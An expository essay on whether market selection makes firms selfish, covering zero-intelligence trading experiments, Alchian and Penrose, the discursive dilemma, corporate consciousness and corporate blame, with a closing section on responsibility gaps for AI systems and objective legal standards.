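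This criticism is correct, and the table supports it. The two kinds of program traded under the same auction rules, so the auction alone can't explain why one kind did so much better. Sunder comes close to conceding the point in a later account, where he assumes that traders "have the judgment to avoid losses".

Critics also dispute that prices settled down. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, prices typically varied about five times as much among constrained programs as among people, with standard deviations of 8.53 and 1.70. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten argued that the programs' average price comes close to the theoretical one only when supply and demand respond to price about equally strongly. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that efficiency also depends on letting the programs keep drawing new random prices. Without these repeated draws, avoiding losses was no longer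 enough, and learning helped a great deal.

The experiment still shows that traders need to think very little for a market to distribute goods well. Alchian's argument suggests that the missing rule might come from bankruptcy. A trader who regularly paid £80 for things worth £60 would run out of money, so eventually most of the remaining traders would be ones who avoided such losses. But this can take years if the trader is rich.

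### Explaining a choice by its surroundings

In 1994 the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational choice theory need not describe anyone's thinking. The theory explains behaviour by assuming that people choose the best means to their goals, and critics often object that real people don't think like this. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, quotes their view that the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity", when people have few real choices.

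Satz and Ferejohn's main example is the firm. One owner may want to be rich, another to pay for a museum, and a third to keep her grandfather's business going. If competition is tight, all three have to keep costs down and charge about the same price. An economist can predict this from the market, and the prediction is the same whoever owns the firm. They also think that political parties, which have to compete for votes, are easier to predict than individual voters. Similarly, peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks because one bad harvest could kill them.

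Satz and Ferejohn accepted that owners and peasants have beliefs and desires, but thought that in these cases their surroundings explain more of their behaviour. They also warned that if firms in highly competitive markets behave as if they cared only about profit, it doesn't follow that people in general, or even the people in those firms, care only about profit.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (2000) that such explanations can explain why a pattern of behaviour is robust without explaining how it arose. Suppose a grocer adds 30 per cent to the cost of everything because her mother did. Family habit explains the markup. But if the markup began to lose her money, she would probably drop it or go out of business, and that explains why we can rely on grocers to charge profitable prices.

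This account applies only to firms that have little choice in how they act. A company with no competitors can overpay its staff, sponsor an orchestra or refuse to pollute, and still make a profit. To explain which of these it does, we have to know what its managers want.

### Penrose's objection

In 1952 Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, attacked Alchian's comparison of competition between firms with natural selection. Levallois explains in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that Penrose accepted analogies as a way to make a dull explanation more vivid, but thought they could explain something only if the two processes had enough in common. She thought these two did not, because firms inherit nothing comparable to genes and the people who run them make deliberate decisions, above all in pursuit of profit.

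Alchian said explicitly that he was not denying that people act on purpose. He began with travellers who choose at random because this makes the effect of selection easy to see, and then added people who copy successful rivals and experiment. Selection and choice can operate together, as when a restaurant owner copies a busier restaurant's menu and customers' choices then determine whether both stay open.

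Penrose also had a political objection, which Levallois thinks later readers have ignored. She complained that biological analogies give the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness' and even inevitability" and distract from ethics and public policy. She cited a remark that the historian Richard Hofstadter attributed to John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil. The remark compared the growth of a large business to that of a prize rose, which a gardener can produce only by sacrificing the buds around it, and called this a law of nature and of God.

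Rockefeller's comparison refutes itself, because a gardener has to cut off the buds. Alchian didn't use his argument to justify what firms do, and explaining why firms dump waste doesn't justify dumping it. But Penrose was right that the analogy can hide how people's decisions affect which firms survive, including decisions about what a firm may put in a river and what it must pay for doing so. Late in life she became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

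### What does a firm pass on?

The lack of heredity is a more serious problem for Alchian. Suppose half the firms in an industry make a profit this year because they happened to pick a good price, and the rest close. If the survivors also pick next year's prices at random, they are no more likely to succeed than a new firm. The economist Sidney Winter made this point in the 1960s. For selection to change how firms behave, some trait of the successful ones has to last and spread, either because those firms grow or because others imitate them.

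Alchian had named imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Winter and Richard Nelson gave a fuller answer in 1982, arguing that a firm's behaviour consists mostly of routines, which are regular ways of, for example, setting prices, hiring staff or checking for faults. Routines persist after the people who follow them leave, and they spread when a firm opens another branch or a rival hires its staff.

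Hodgson and the management theorist Thorbjørn Knudsen took the comparison further, describing routines as replicators and firms as the vehicles that carry them. Nelson was wary of this, and said in a 2007 exchange that economists should start from what they observe in industries rather than from a theory made for biology. Hodgson and Knudsen replied that a good general theory gives economists hypotheses to test.

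If routines are replicators, we can call one selfish in the sense that applies to genes. For example, a routine of emptying tanks into the river may become more common while the routine of calling the contractor becomes rarer. The first routine would then be selfish because it spread by displacing the second, regardless of how it affected people downstream.

A routine could also spread while harming the firms that use it. Suppose consultants persuade one company after another to adopt a yearly staff appraisal that takes a week's work and improves nothing. The appraisal will become more common, much as the t-haplotype does among mice, if it spreads to new firms faster than it drives its users out of business. This is possible only because firms can copy routines from one another without first seeing whether they increase profits.

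### Are the survivors the most profitable firms?

Even with reliable inheritance, selection may favour something other than maximising profit. In 1999 the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modelled firms whose earnings fluctuate and whose owners decide how much to take out. An owner who wants the greatest value from the firm and prefers money now to money later will not let its cash reserve grow indefinitely. But a firm with a limited reserve will eventually have a run of losses long enough to ruin it.

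Suppose a firm gains £1 million in a good year and loses £1 million in a bad one, and six years in ten are good. It starts with a reserve of £3 million and closes if the reserve runs out. If the owners take out everything above £3 million, three bad years in a row are enough to ruin the firm. The chance of that in any particular three years is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 per cent, so it is certain to happen eventually. If they take out nothing, the chance that the firm will ever fail is

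(0.4/0.6)³ = 8/27

or about 30 per cent. It has a 70 per cent chance of lasting for ever, although owners who never take any money out are hardly maximising what they get from it. Dutta and Radner concluded that if new firms behave in a variety of ways, practically all the firms that survive for a very long time will be ones that did not maximise profits.

Selection can also favour a strategy that does badly once it is common. In a 1990 tournament, trading programs competed for prizes proportional to their trading profits. The winner, written by Todd Kaplan, waited while others negotiated, then took the deal when a bid and an asking price were close. John Rust and colleagues then increased the share of the more profitable programs from round to round. Kaplan's program spread at first, but the market worked badly once most traders were waiting for somebody else to negotiate.

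Evidence from real firms suggests that market selection is often slow. In a 2011 review, the economist Chad Syverson reported that an American factory near the top of its industry typically made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one near the bottom. Such gaps could hardly persist if competition quickly removed every less productive firm. In 2008 Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson found that, among makers of simple products such as concrete and sugar, a factory's survival depended more on demand for its output than on its efficiency. In 2020 Ryan Decker and colleagues found that the link between an American firm's productivity and its growth had weakened over recent decades.

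These studies measure productivity and demand, not managers' aims. Their results are more consistent with Alchian's modest claim that firms have to do well enough to stay in business than with the idea that only maximisers survive.

### Profit without selfishness

A firm that maximises its profit is not necessarily selfish by effect. Suppose a potter makes a bowl for £5 and sells it for £8 to a customer who would have paid up to £12. Both are better off than they would be without the sale, the potter by £3 and the customer by £4, even if the potter cares only about money.

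Suppose the firm with the chemical waste saves £10 on each barrel by emptying it into the river, and for each barrel the people downstream lose clean water worth £15 to them. Compared with paying the contractor, the firm gains and its neighbours lose, so dumping is selfish by effect. It also destroys £5 of value overall, but it would be selfish even if the neighbours lost only £5, because the firm would still be gaining at their expense.

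The potter's sale can look selfish, depending on what we compare it with. If she would otherwise have charged £6, charging £8 gives her £2 more and leaves the customer £2 worse off. If a rival with the same costs would otherwise have sold the customer a bowl for £9, the rival loses a profit of £4. Seeking profit is therefore free of selfish effects only if we compare the sale with no sale and count only the buyer and the seller. That is the right comparison for deciding whether the trade harms the customer, who can refuse it. The neighbours can't refuse the dumping in the river, and they lose £15 whether we compare it with treating the waste or with closing the factory.

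Economists call a cost like the neighbours' an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Gode and Sunder's measure of efficiency leaves out such costs, so the constrained programs would still have scored about 99 per cent if every trade had also polluted a river.

### When competition leaves no room for scruples

Whether competition forces a firm to dump its waste depends on whether the price covers the cost of treating it. Suppose making a batch of goods costs £80 and produces a barrel of waste that costs another £10 to treat. If the batch sells for £95, a firm that treats its waste makes £5 and one that dumps it makes £15. Both survive, so the managers can choose. If the dumpers expand and the price falls to £85, they still make £5, but a firm that treats its waste loses £5. It can cover the loss from its reserves for a while, or find customers who will pay extra for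 clean production. Otherwise it has to start dumping or close.

The same competition can have the opposite result under a different law. If the government charges £15 for every barrel dumped in the river, a dumper's costs rise to £95, while a firm that treats its waste still spends £90. Firms that keep dumping are now the ones at risk of closing. Even managers who care only about profit will hire the contractor, so the river can stay clean without anyone becoming less selfish.

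We can also learn more about managers' motives at some prices than at others. Managers who dump waste when the goods sell for £95 could have paid for treatment and still made a profit, so dumping it is some evidence that they care little about the people downstream. At £85, a manager who hates pollution and one who has never thought about it may both dump the waste to keep the factory open.

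## Is a firm an agent with interests of its own, and can it be blamed?

If the firm empties its tank into the river when it could have afforded to treat the waste, people downstream will want to blame somebody. The manager who gave the order may say the board decided it, and most of the directors may say they opposed it. They could all be telling the truth. Some philosophers conclude that the firm itself made the decision, and that we can blame it as well as the people in it.

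### How a board can decide what most of its directors oppose

The philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that corporations act in their own right because they have an "internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for when a decision counts as the company's. When an accountant pays a contractor under these rules, the company has paid, but if she uses the company's account to pay her own gas bill, she is stealing from it.

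Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group with such rules can hold a view that most of its members reject. Their argument is stronger than French's, since a sceptic could say that French had only described how people in firms work together. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the underlying problem the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges.

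Suppose three directors vote, and the firm's policy is to empty the tank if and only if the river will dilute the waste to a safe level and paying for treatment would lead to job losses.

| | Is it safe? | Would treatment cost jobs? | Empty the tank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amir** | Yes | No | No |
| **Beth** | No | Yes | No |
| **Carol** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director has applied the policy correctly, but the three majority views together contradict it. The board could vote only on the two conditions and apply the policy to the results, but then the firm would empty the tank although two of its three directors oppose doing so. Or it could keep the vote against emptying the tank and withdraw one of its findings, for instance by declaring the waste unsafe, although two directors think it is safe. Either way, the board would become consistent by committing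 itself to something that most directors reject.

In a starker example from Pettit, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose giving up the rise. But two of the three accept each condition, so a vote on the conditions would commit the group to a sacrifice that no member supports.

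Pettit thinks a group that let its contradictions stand would suffer for it over time. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on other spending. One member wants to pay for defence by cutting other spending, another wants to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third wants to raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's views are consistent, but the majorities favour more spending on everything and no new taxes. A party that announced this would be ridiculed, so it has to let some of its earlier decisions settle later ones. Requiring unanimous votes would also prevent contradictions, but it would leave the party unable to decide many pressing questions.

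### Beliefs and goals without feelings

Pettit concludes that a group that keeps its views consistent in this way, and acts on them, is an agent distinct from its members. He accepts that it is an unusual agent, because it perceives things only through its members, forms yes-or-no judgements instead of degrees of confidence, and rarely has views on matters beyond its purposes.

These views are functional states. Once the board has found that the waste is safe, its lawyers tell the regulator so, its engineers stop looking for alternatives and its buyers order no protective equipment. The finding functions as a belief, and may continue to do so after all three directors have retired. We can say this without supposing that the firm feels confident. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) applies the same reasoning to awareness. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence if it can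 retrieve, report and act on it. List also describes a university that does something like sleeping when it closes its offices for the vacation, lets its email servers send automatic replies, and becomes active again only for an emergency such as a scandal in the press.

List also argues that if social scientists can't explain what a firm does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, much as physicists' need for gravity is a reason to believe in gravity. This argument is weakest where competition leaves a firm little choice. It is stronger for a monopoly, because the firm's policies and past promises may help us predict what it will do.

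In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) questions whether group agents are real. In related work, Moen argues that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically members behave. Beth, for example, can see that voting on the two conditions will lead the firm to empty the tank. If she falsely says that treatment would not lead to job losses, that condition fails by two votes to one and the tank stays shut. Beth's aims and her expectations about the others' votes then explain the outcome better than the firm's beliefs do.

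This is a serious objection to treating the board's decision as the product of the firm's own reasoning. But Beth's strategic vote also puts the firm on record as believing something she never believed, that it can treat its waste without losing jobs. If the managers ask for redundancies next year to pay for treatment, the unions will quote that finding, and the firm will have to stand by it or explain why it has changed its mind.

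### A web of contracts

Many economists think it is a mistake to say that a firm believes or wants anything. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, described most organisations as legal fictions through which individuals make contracts with one another. Workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders all want different things, and what we call the firm's behaviour is the balance they reach. Jensen and Meckling complained that economists had treated the firm as a "black box" that maximises profit, without explaining how people with conflicting aims could produce that result. They compared the firm to the wheat market, which nobody supposes has intentions, and thought it was equally misleading to ask whether a firm has social responsibilities.

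Gindis (2009) objects that accounts of this kind either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to its parts. The contracts are hard to describe without mentioning the firm. The contractor who treats the waste has an agreement with the company, not with its shareholders, and the agreement still holds if every shareholder sells their shares. The company is therefore a separate party in law, but this doesn't mean that it wants anything, since a legislature could give the same status to a ship or a river.

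The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that we attribute beliefs to a group only as an indirect way of attributing them to its members. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. Pettit replies that this can't be right for groups that reason collectively. "The firm decided to empty the tank" does not mean that most directors were in favour, because most were against.

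Quinton's simple version fails, but a more careful individualist can reply that the firm's decision consists only of three people's votes on two questions and their willingness to follow a rule. Pettit agrees that a group can't exist without its members, and List agrees that what the members do determines what the group does. They deny only that we can work out the group's view on a question from the members' views on that same question. So the discursive dilemma shows that a firm's decisions can depend on its members in a complicated way, and people may reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to make the firm an additional agent.

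A milder position is that corporate minds are useful fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of it: that "the firm wants" is only a metaphor, that the agency really belongs to particular individuals for whom the firm is a front, and that social scientists could do without group agents in their theories. Against the idea of a front, *How to tell if a group is an agent* points out that the groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments with other people, as individuals can.

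That is a good reply when the firm's commitments bind whoever runs it. It fails for a company whose only owner ignores its rules whenever they are inconvenient. If she promises through the company to treat the waste and then changes her mind, we need to understand her mind rather than the company's.

### Could a firm feel anything?

List thinks that firms can be agents but almost certainly aren't conscious. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a physical system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this interdependence.

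To calculate Φ in the simplified version that List uses, we divide the system into two parts, set one at random and measure how unpredictable the other becomes. We repeat this in the opposite direction, add the results and adjust for the size of the smaller part. Φ is the figure for the division with the lowest total. Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. Setting either at random makes the other completely unpredictable, which gives one bit of uncertainty in each direction, so Φ is 2. If each switch instead reverses its own last position, neither affects the other and Φ is zero.

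The parts of a firm depend on one another only loosely. If somebody replaced the sales office's messages with random ones, the factory's orders would be muddled, but most of its work would go on as before. List adds that even a board of directors would keep some order if a random process replaced some of its members, and that most of the thinking in a firm takes place inside individual heads. He therefore expects a firm's Φ, Tononi's measure of integration, to be far below that of a mouse's brain. Under Tononi's theory, when one system contains another, only the more integrated one is conscious, which here would be the employee.

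The theory is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that would do only mechanical arithmetic but have a very high Φ. List replies that his own argument needs only the weaker claim that nothing can be very conscious without a high Φ.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should accept that some groups are probably conscious. Materialists think that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. Schwitzgebel asks them to imagine visitors from another planet who look like woolly mammoths, make friends, hold political office and love Shakespeare. Each visitor has ten million insects in its head instead of neurons, and no single insect has heard of Shakespeare. He thinks it would be prejudice to deny that the visitors are conscious. If they are conscious, then a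 group can be conscious, and the United States seems to qualify because it takes in information, monitors itself, and responds to threats at least as intelligently as a rabbit does.

He also estimates how much its members are connected. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells in an eye. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is

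3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

which is the same as for the brain.

By this count, a firm with 1,000 employees would have about 3 × 10⁸ connections, far fewer than a country. A mouse has somewhat under 10⁸ neurons, so if each has 1,000 connections, its brain has up to 10¹¹. A firm would need about 300,000 employees to match that. Schwitzgebel doesn't think quantity alone is enough for consciousness, since a large download isn't conscious, but his argument is clearly weaker for the firm with the tank than for a country.

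He has a good objection to Tononi's rule that only the most integrated level is conscious. The rule implies that, in a large and complicated enough election, one more postal vote could make every voter unconscious, although they would all go on talking as before. His reply to an objection that the philosopher David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing it, is less convincing. The objection is that a group may owe its intelligence mainly to its members' intelligence and only slightly to the connections between them. The insects do not understand Shakespeare, so the visitor's remarks about *Hamlet* must come from how the insects work together. By contrast, when a firm announces that it is "deeply saddened" by a spill, a press officer who knows what sadness is wrote the sentence.

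In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposes a principle that would let materialists avoid concluding that the United States is probably conscious. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle looks ad hoc and may not even rule out consciousness in existing groups. The dispute is about what materialists have to accept, and neither side has direct evidence that any group feels anything.

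### Whose interests does a selfish firm serve?

Suppose a company that makes photographic film has £50 million in the bank and hardly any customers. It could close and pay the money to its shareholders. Instead it spends it all on a new product that will probably bring back £30 million over ten years. The shareholders can expect to lose £20 million, the managers keep their jobs, and the company survives.

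Jensen and Meckling's account explains this case well, because it is mainly about conflicts between managers and owners. A manager who owns a whole firm and would enjoy a new office as much as £30,000 in cash won't buy one for £100,000. If she has sold 90 per cent of the shares, the office costs her only £10,000 and the other shareholders £90,000, so she may well buy it. Economists call such losses agency costs. On this view, someone who calls the film company selfish should say which people gained, and here it was the managers. If the company had closed its factory without warning and paid out the cash, "selfish" would have referred to the shareholders.

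An individualist would then ask about the managers' motives. They might have been protecting their salaries, or they might have sincerely thought the town needed the factory. They gain the same in both cases, but only in the first are they selfish by motive.

Those who believe in group agents can add a third possibility. Perhaps no manager much wanted to save the company, but its rules require every surplus to go into new products, its planning department exists to find those products, and new recruits learn to follow the same practice. If the company keeps working towards its own survival as the people in it change, survival is one of its goals. This is clearest when its departments work together. If the sales staff want growth and the lawyers want a quiet closure, the company lacks the unity of purpose that Okasha requires of an agent.

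It is harder to say whether survival is also in the company's interests. A torpedo has a goal, but hitting the ship does it no good. A company is a better candidate for having interests, because it replaces its staff, repairs its buildings and finds the money it needs to continue, much as a plant maintains itself. Bedau thinks that plants have interests although they presumably feel nothing. But some companies are set up for a single job, such as digging a tunnel, and when one finishes the job and closes, nothing bad seems to have happened to it.

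Even if firms have interests, those interests may not matter morally. List thinks that only something with at least the potential for feeling can matter for its own sake. He would give a company the right to own property or sign contracts if this helped people, as a university's rights help it to teach, but he would not protect the company for its own sake. So if the film company survives at its shareholders' expense, we can call it selfish by effect, measuring its gain as the extra years it operates compared with closing. We don't have to count its survival as a benefit to be weighed against their £20 million.

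### A firm with a social purpose

A hypothetical bakery's founding documents say that it exists to employ people who have been in prison. It pays no dividends and puts any profit into training. It wins a contract to supply the town's schools, and the bakery that used to supply them closes.

The new bakery is selfish by effect if we compare its sales with what they would have been had it not bid. But none of the three answers about the film company fits it easily. The bakery has no shareholders, and its managers earn no more than before. If we follow Jensen and Meckling and look at the people who gained, we find the former prisoners it can now hire, and few people would call them selfish for accepting jobs. If the bakery is an agent, its goal is to help other people, and growth is only a means of helping more of them.

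The documents might not describe what guides the bakery, however. Suppose a supermarket offers it an order worth £200,000 a year, on condition that it replaces its trainees with experienced bakers. If it accepts, and keeps accepting such offers until no former prisoners work there, its functional goal has become growth. It might defend the first order as a way to pay for training later, but that defence gets weaker each year that the training doesn't happen.

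A critic might then say that the bakery is lying about its purpose. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* discusses a similar charge against the oil company BP, which said that the chemicals it used to clean up a spill were safe. The charge assumes that a group can have beliefs, because BP lied only if BP itself believed the chemicals were unsafe. One chemist's doubts would not be enough. To support the charge against the bakery, the critic would need evidence such as a board-approved business plan that already left out the trainees.

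The contractual view explains this accusation less well. On that view, we can accuse a particular manager of deceiving the schools or the donors. But the managers may have changed several times, each honestly repeating the statement of purpose while taking one more order, so that no individual lied. We could still criticise the bakery for failing to do what it says it does.

### Can we blame something that feels nothing?

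In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. The inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but, as List recounts, the courts held nobody as responsible as most people would have thought appropriate. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The blame each employee deserved seems to add up to less than we would have given one person who had done what the company did.

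The board with the tank could leave a similar gap. Suppose the waste turns out to be dangerous. Beth said so and voted against emptying the tank. Amir thought it was safe but also voted against. Only Carol wanted to empty the tank, and she honestly believed it was safe. List would still hold the directors responsible for the parts they played, including designing or approving a bad procedure. He thinks we can blame the firm as well.

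A gap in responsibility doesn't by itself justify holding a firm responsible, since a hurricane can also do damage for which no person is to blame. List sets three conditions for holding something responsible. It must be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and respond to those judgements, it must have access to the information it needs, and it must control what it does. He thinks a well-run company can meet them. The company may have an ethics committee, and we can write to the company, object to what it has done and get an answer that gives reasons, which we can't do with a hurricane or a dog. A company may be able to answer only because its staff can, but List thinks it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons as long as it does.

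None of these conditions involves feeling. But when we call a person selfish, we often hope they will feel ashamed, and blame can seem misplaced if its target can't feel it. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that companies can have states that work as guilt does. A guilty person admits the wrong, tries to repair the damage, and acts differently next time, even when nobody is watching. A company could do the same by publishing what went wrong, compensating the people downstream, and changing its policy so that one director's warning about safety is enough to keep the tank shut.

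A company that apologises only to reduce its fine would not be guilty in this sense, just as a child who says sorry to get his pudding need not be. The difference would show in whether the company kept the new rule after the inspectors had gone. This seems a fair account of what guilt does, but it leaves out that guilt is unpleasant, which is part of why people think wrongdoers deserve it. If the firm pays a £10 million fine, only shareholders, employees and customers can suffer from it, and some of them opposed the dumping.

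We can therefore still criticise a firm that feels nothing by calling it selfish, because giving too little weight to others is a fault in how it makes decisions. Under its policy, the board considered whether treatment would lead to job losses at the firm, but not whether the people downstream agreed to the risk. We can demand that the board change the policy, but we can't sensibly want the firm itself to suffer, as we might want a person to.

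### Judging conduct without looking for intentions

List thinks AI systems could leave responsibility gaps too, and that we can treat these systems the same way as firms. He suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. A program that can respond to moral reasons might be responsible for what it does, and he doesn't think electronic hardware rules this out. He thinks a program without this ability should not make high-stakes decisions unless a person or a company takes full responsibility for it. He also suggests strict liability, under which the owner pays for any harm even when not at fault, as food producers do in some cases.

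The Q-learning pricing programs fail List's first condition because they cannot take customers into account. The language models that Lee tested in 2026 can discuss whether a price is fair, but to meet the condition they would also have to change a price because it was unfair, even when the owner wanted more profit.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should judge AI programs by objective standards, because the programs lack intentions. Many legal rules depend on what somebody meant to do, so a company might escape such a rule by replacing an employee with a program. Under an objective standard, a court instead compares the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Courts already judge careless driving this way, so a driver who was doing his best can still be liable.

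When an employee does harm by acting unreasonably at work, the law often makes the employer pay. List reports that a reviewer of his paper suggested the law could do the same to a company whose program does harm by acting unreasonably while serving the company's purposes. Neither the court nor the injured person would have to decide whether the program was a moral agent.

This is a practical way to close the gap, but it doesn't measure selfishness. On one common version of the standard, conduct is unreasonable if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm did, whether a director, a committee or a program gave the order. Emptying the tank would pass this test if treating the waste would have cost more than the damage it did, but it would still be selfish by effect.
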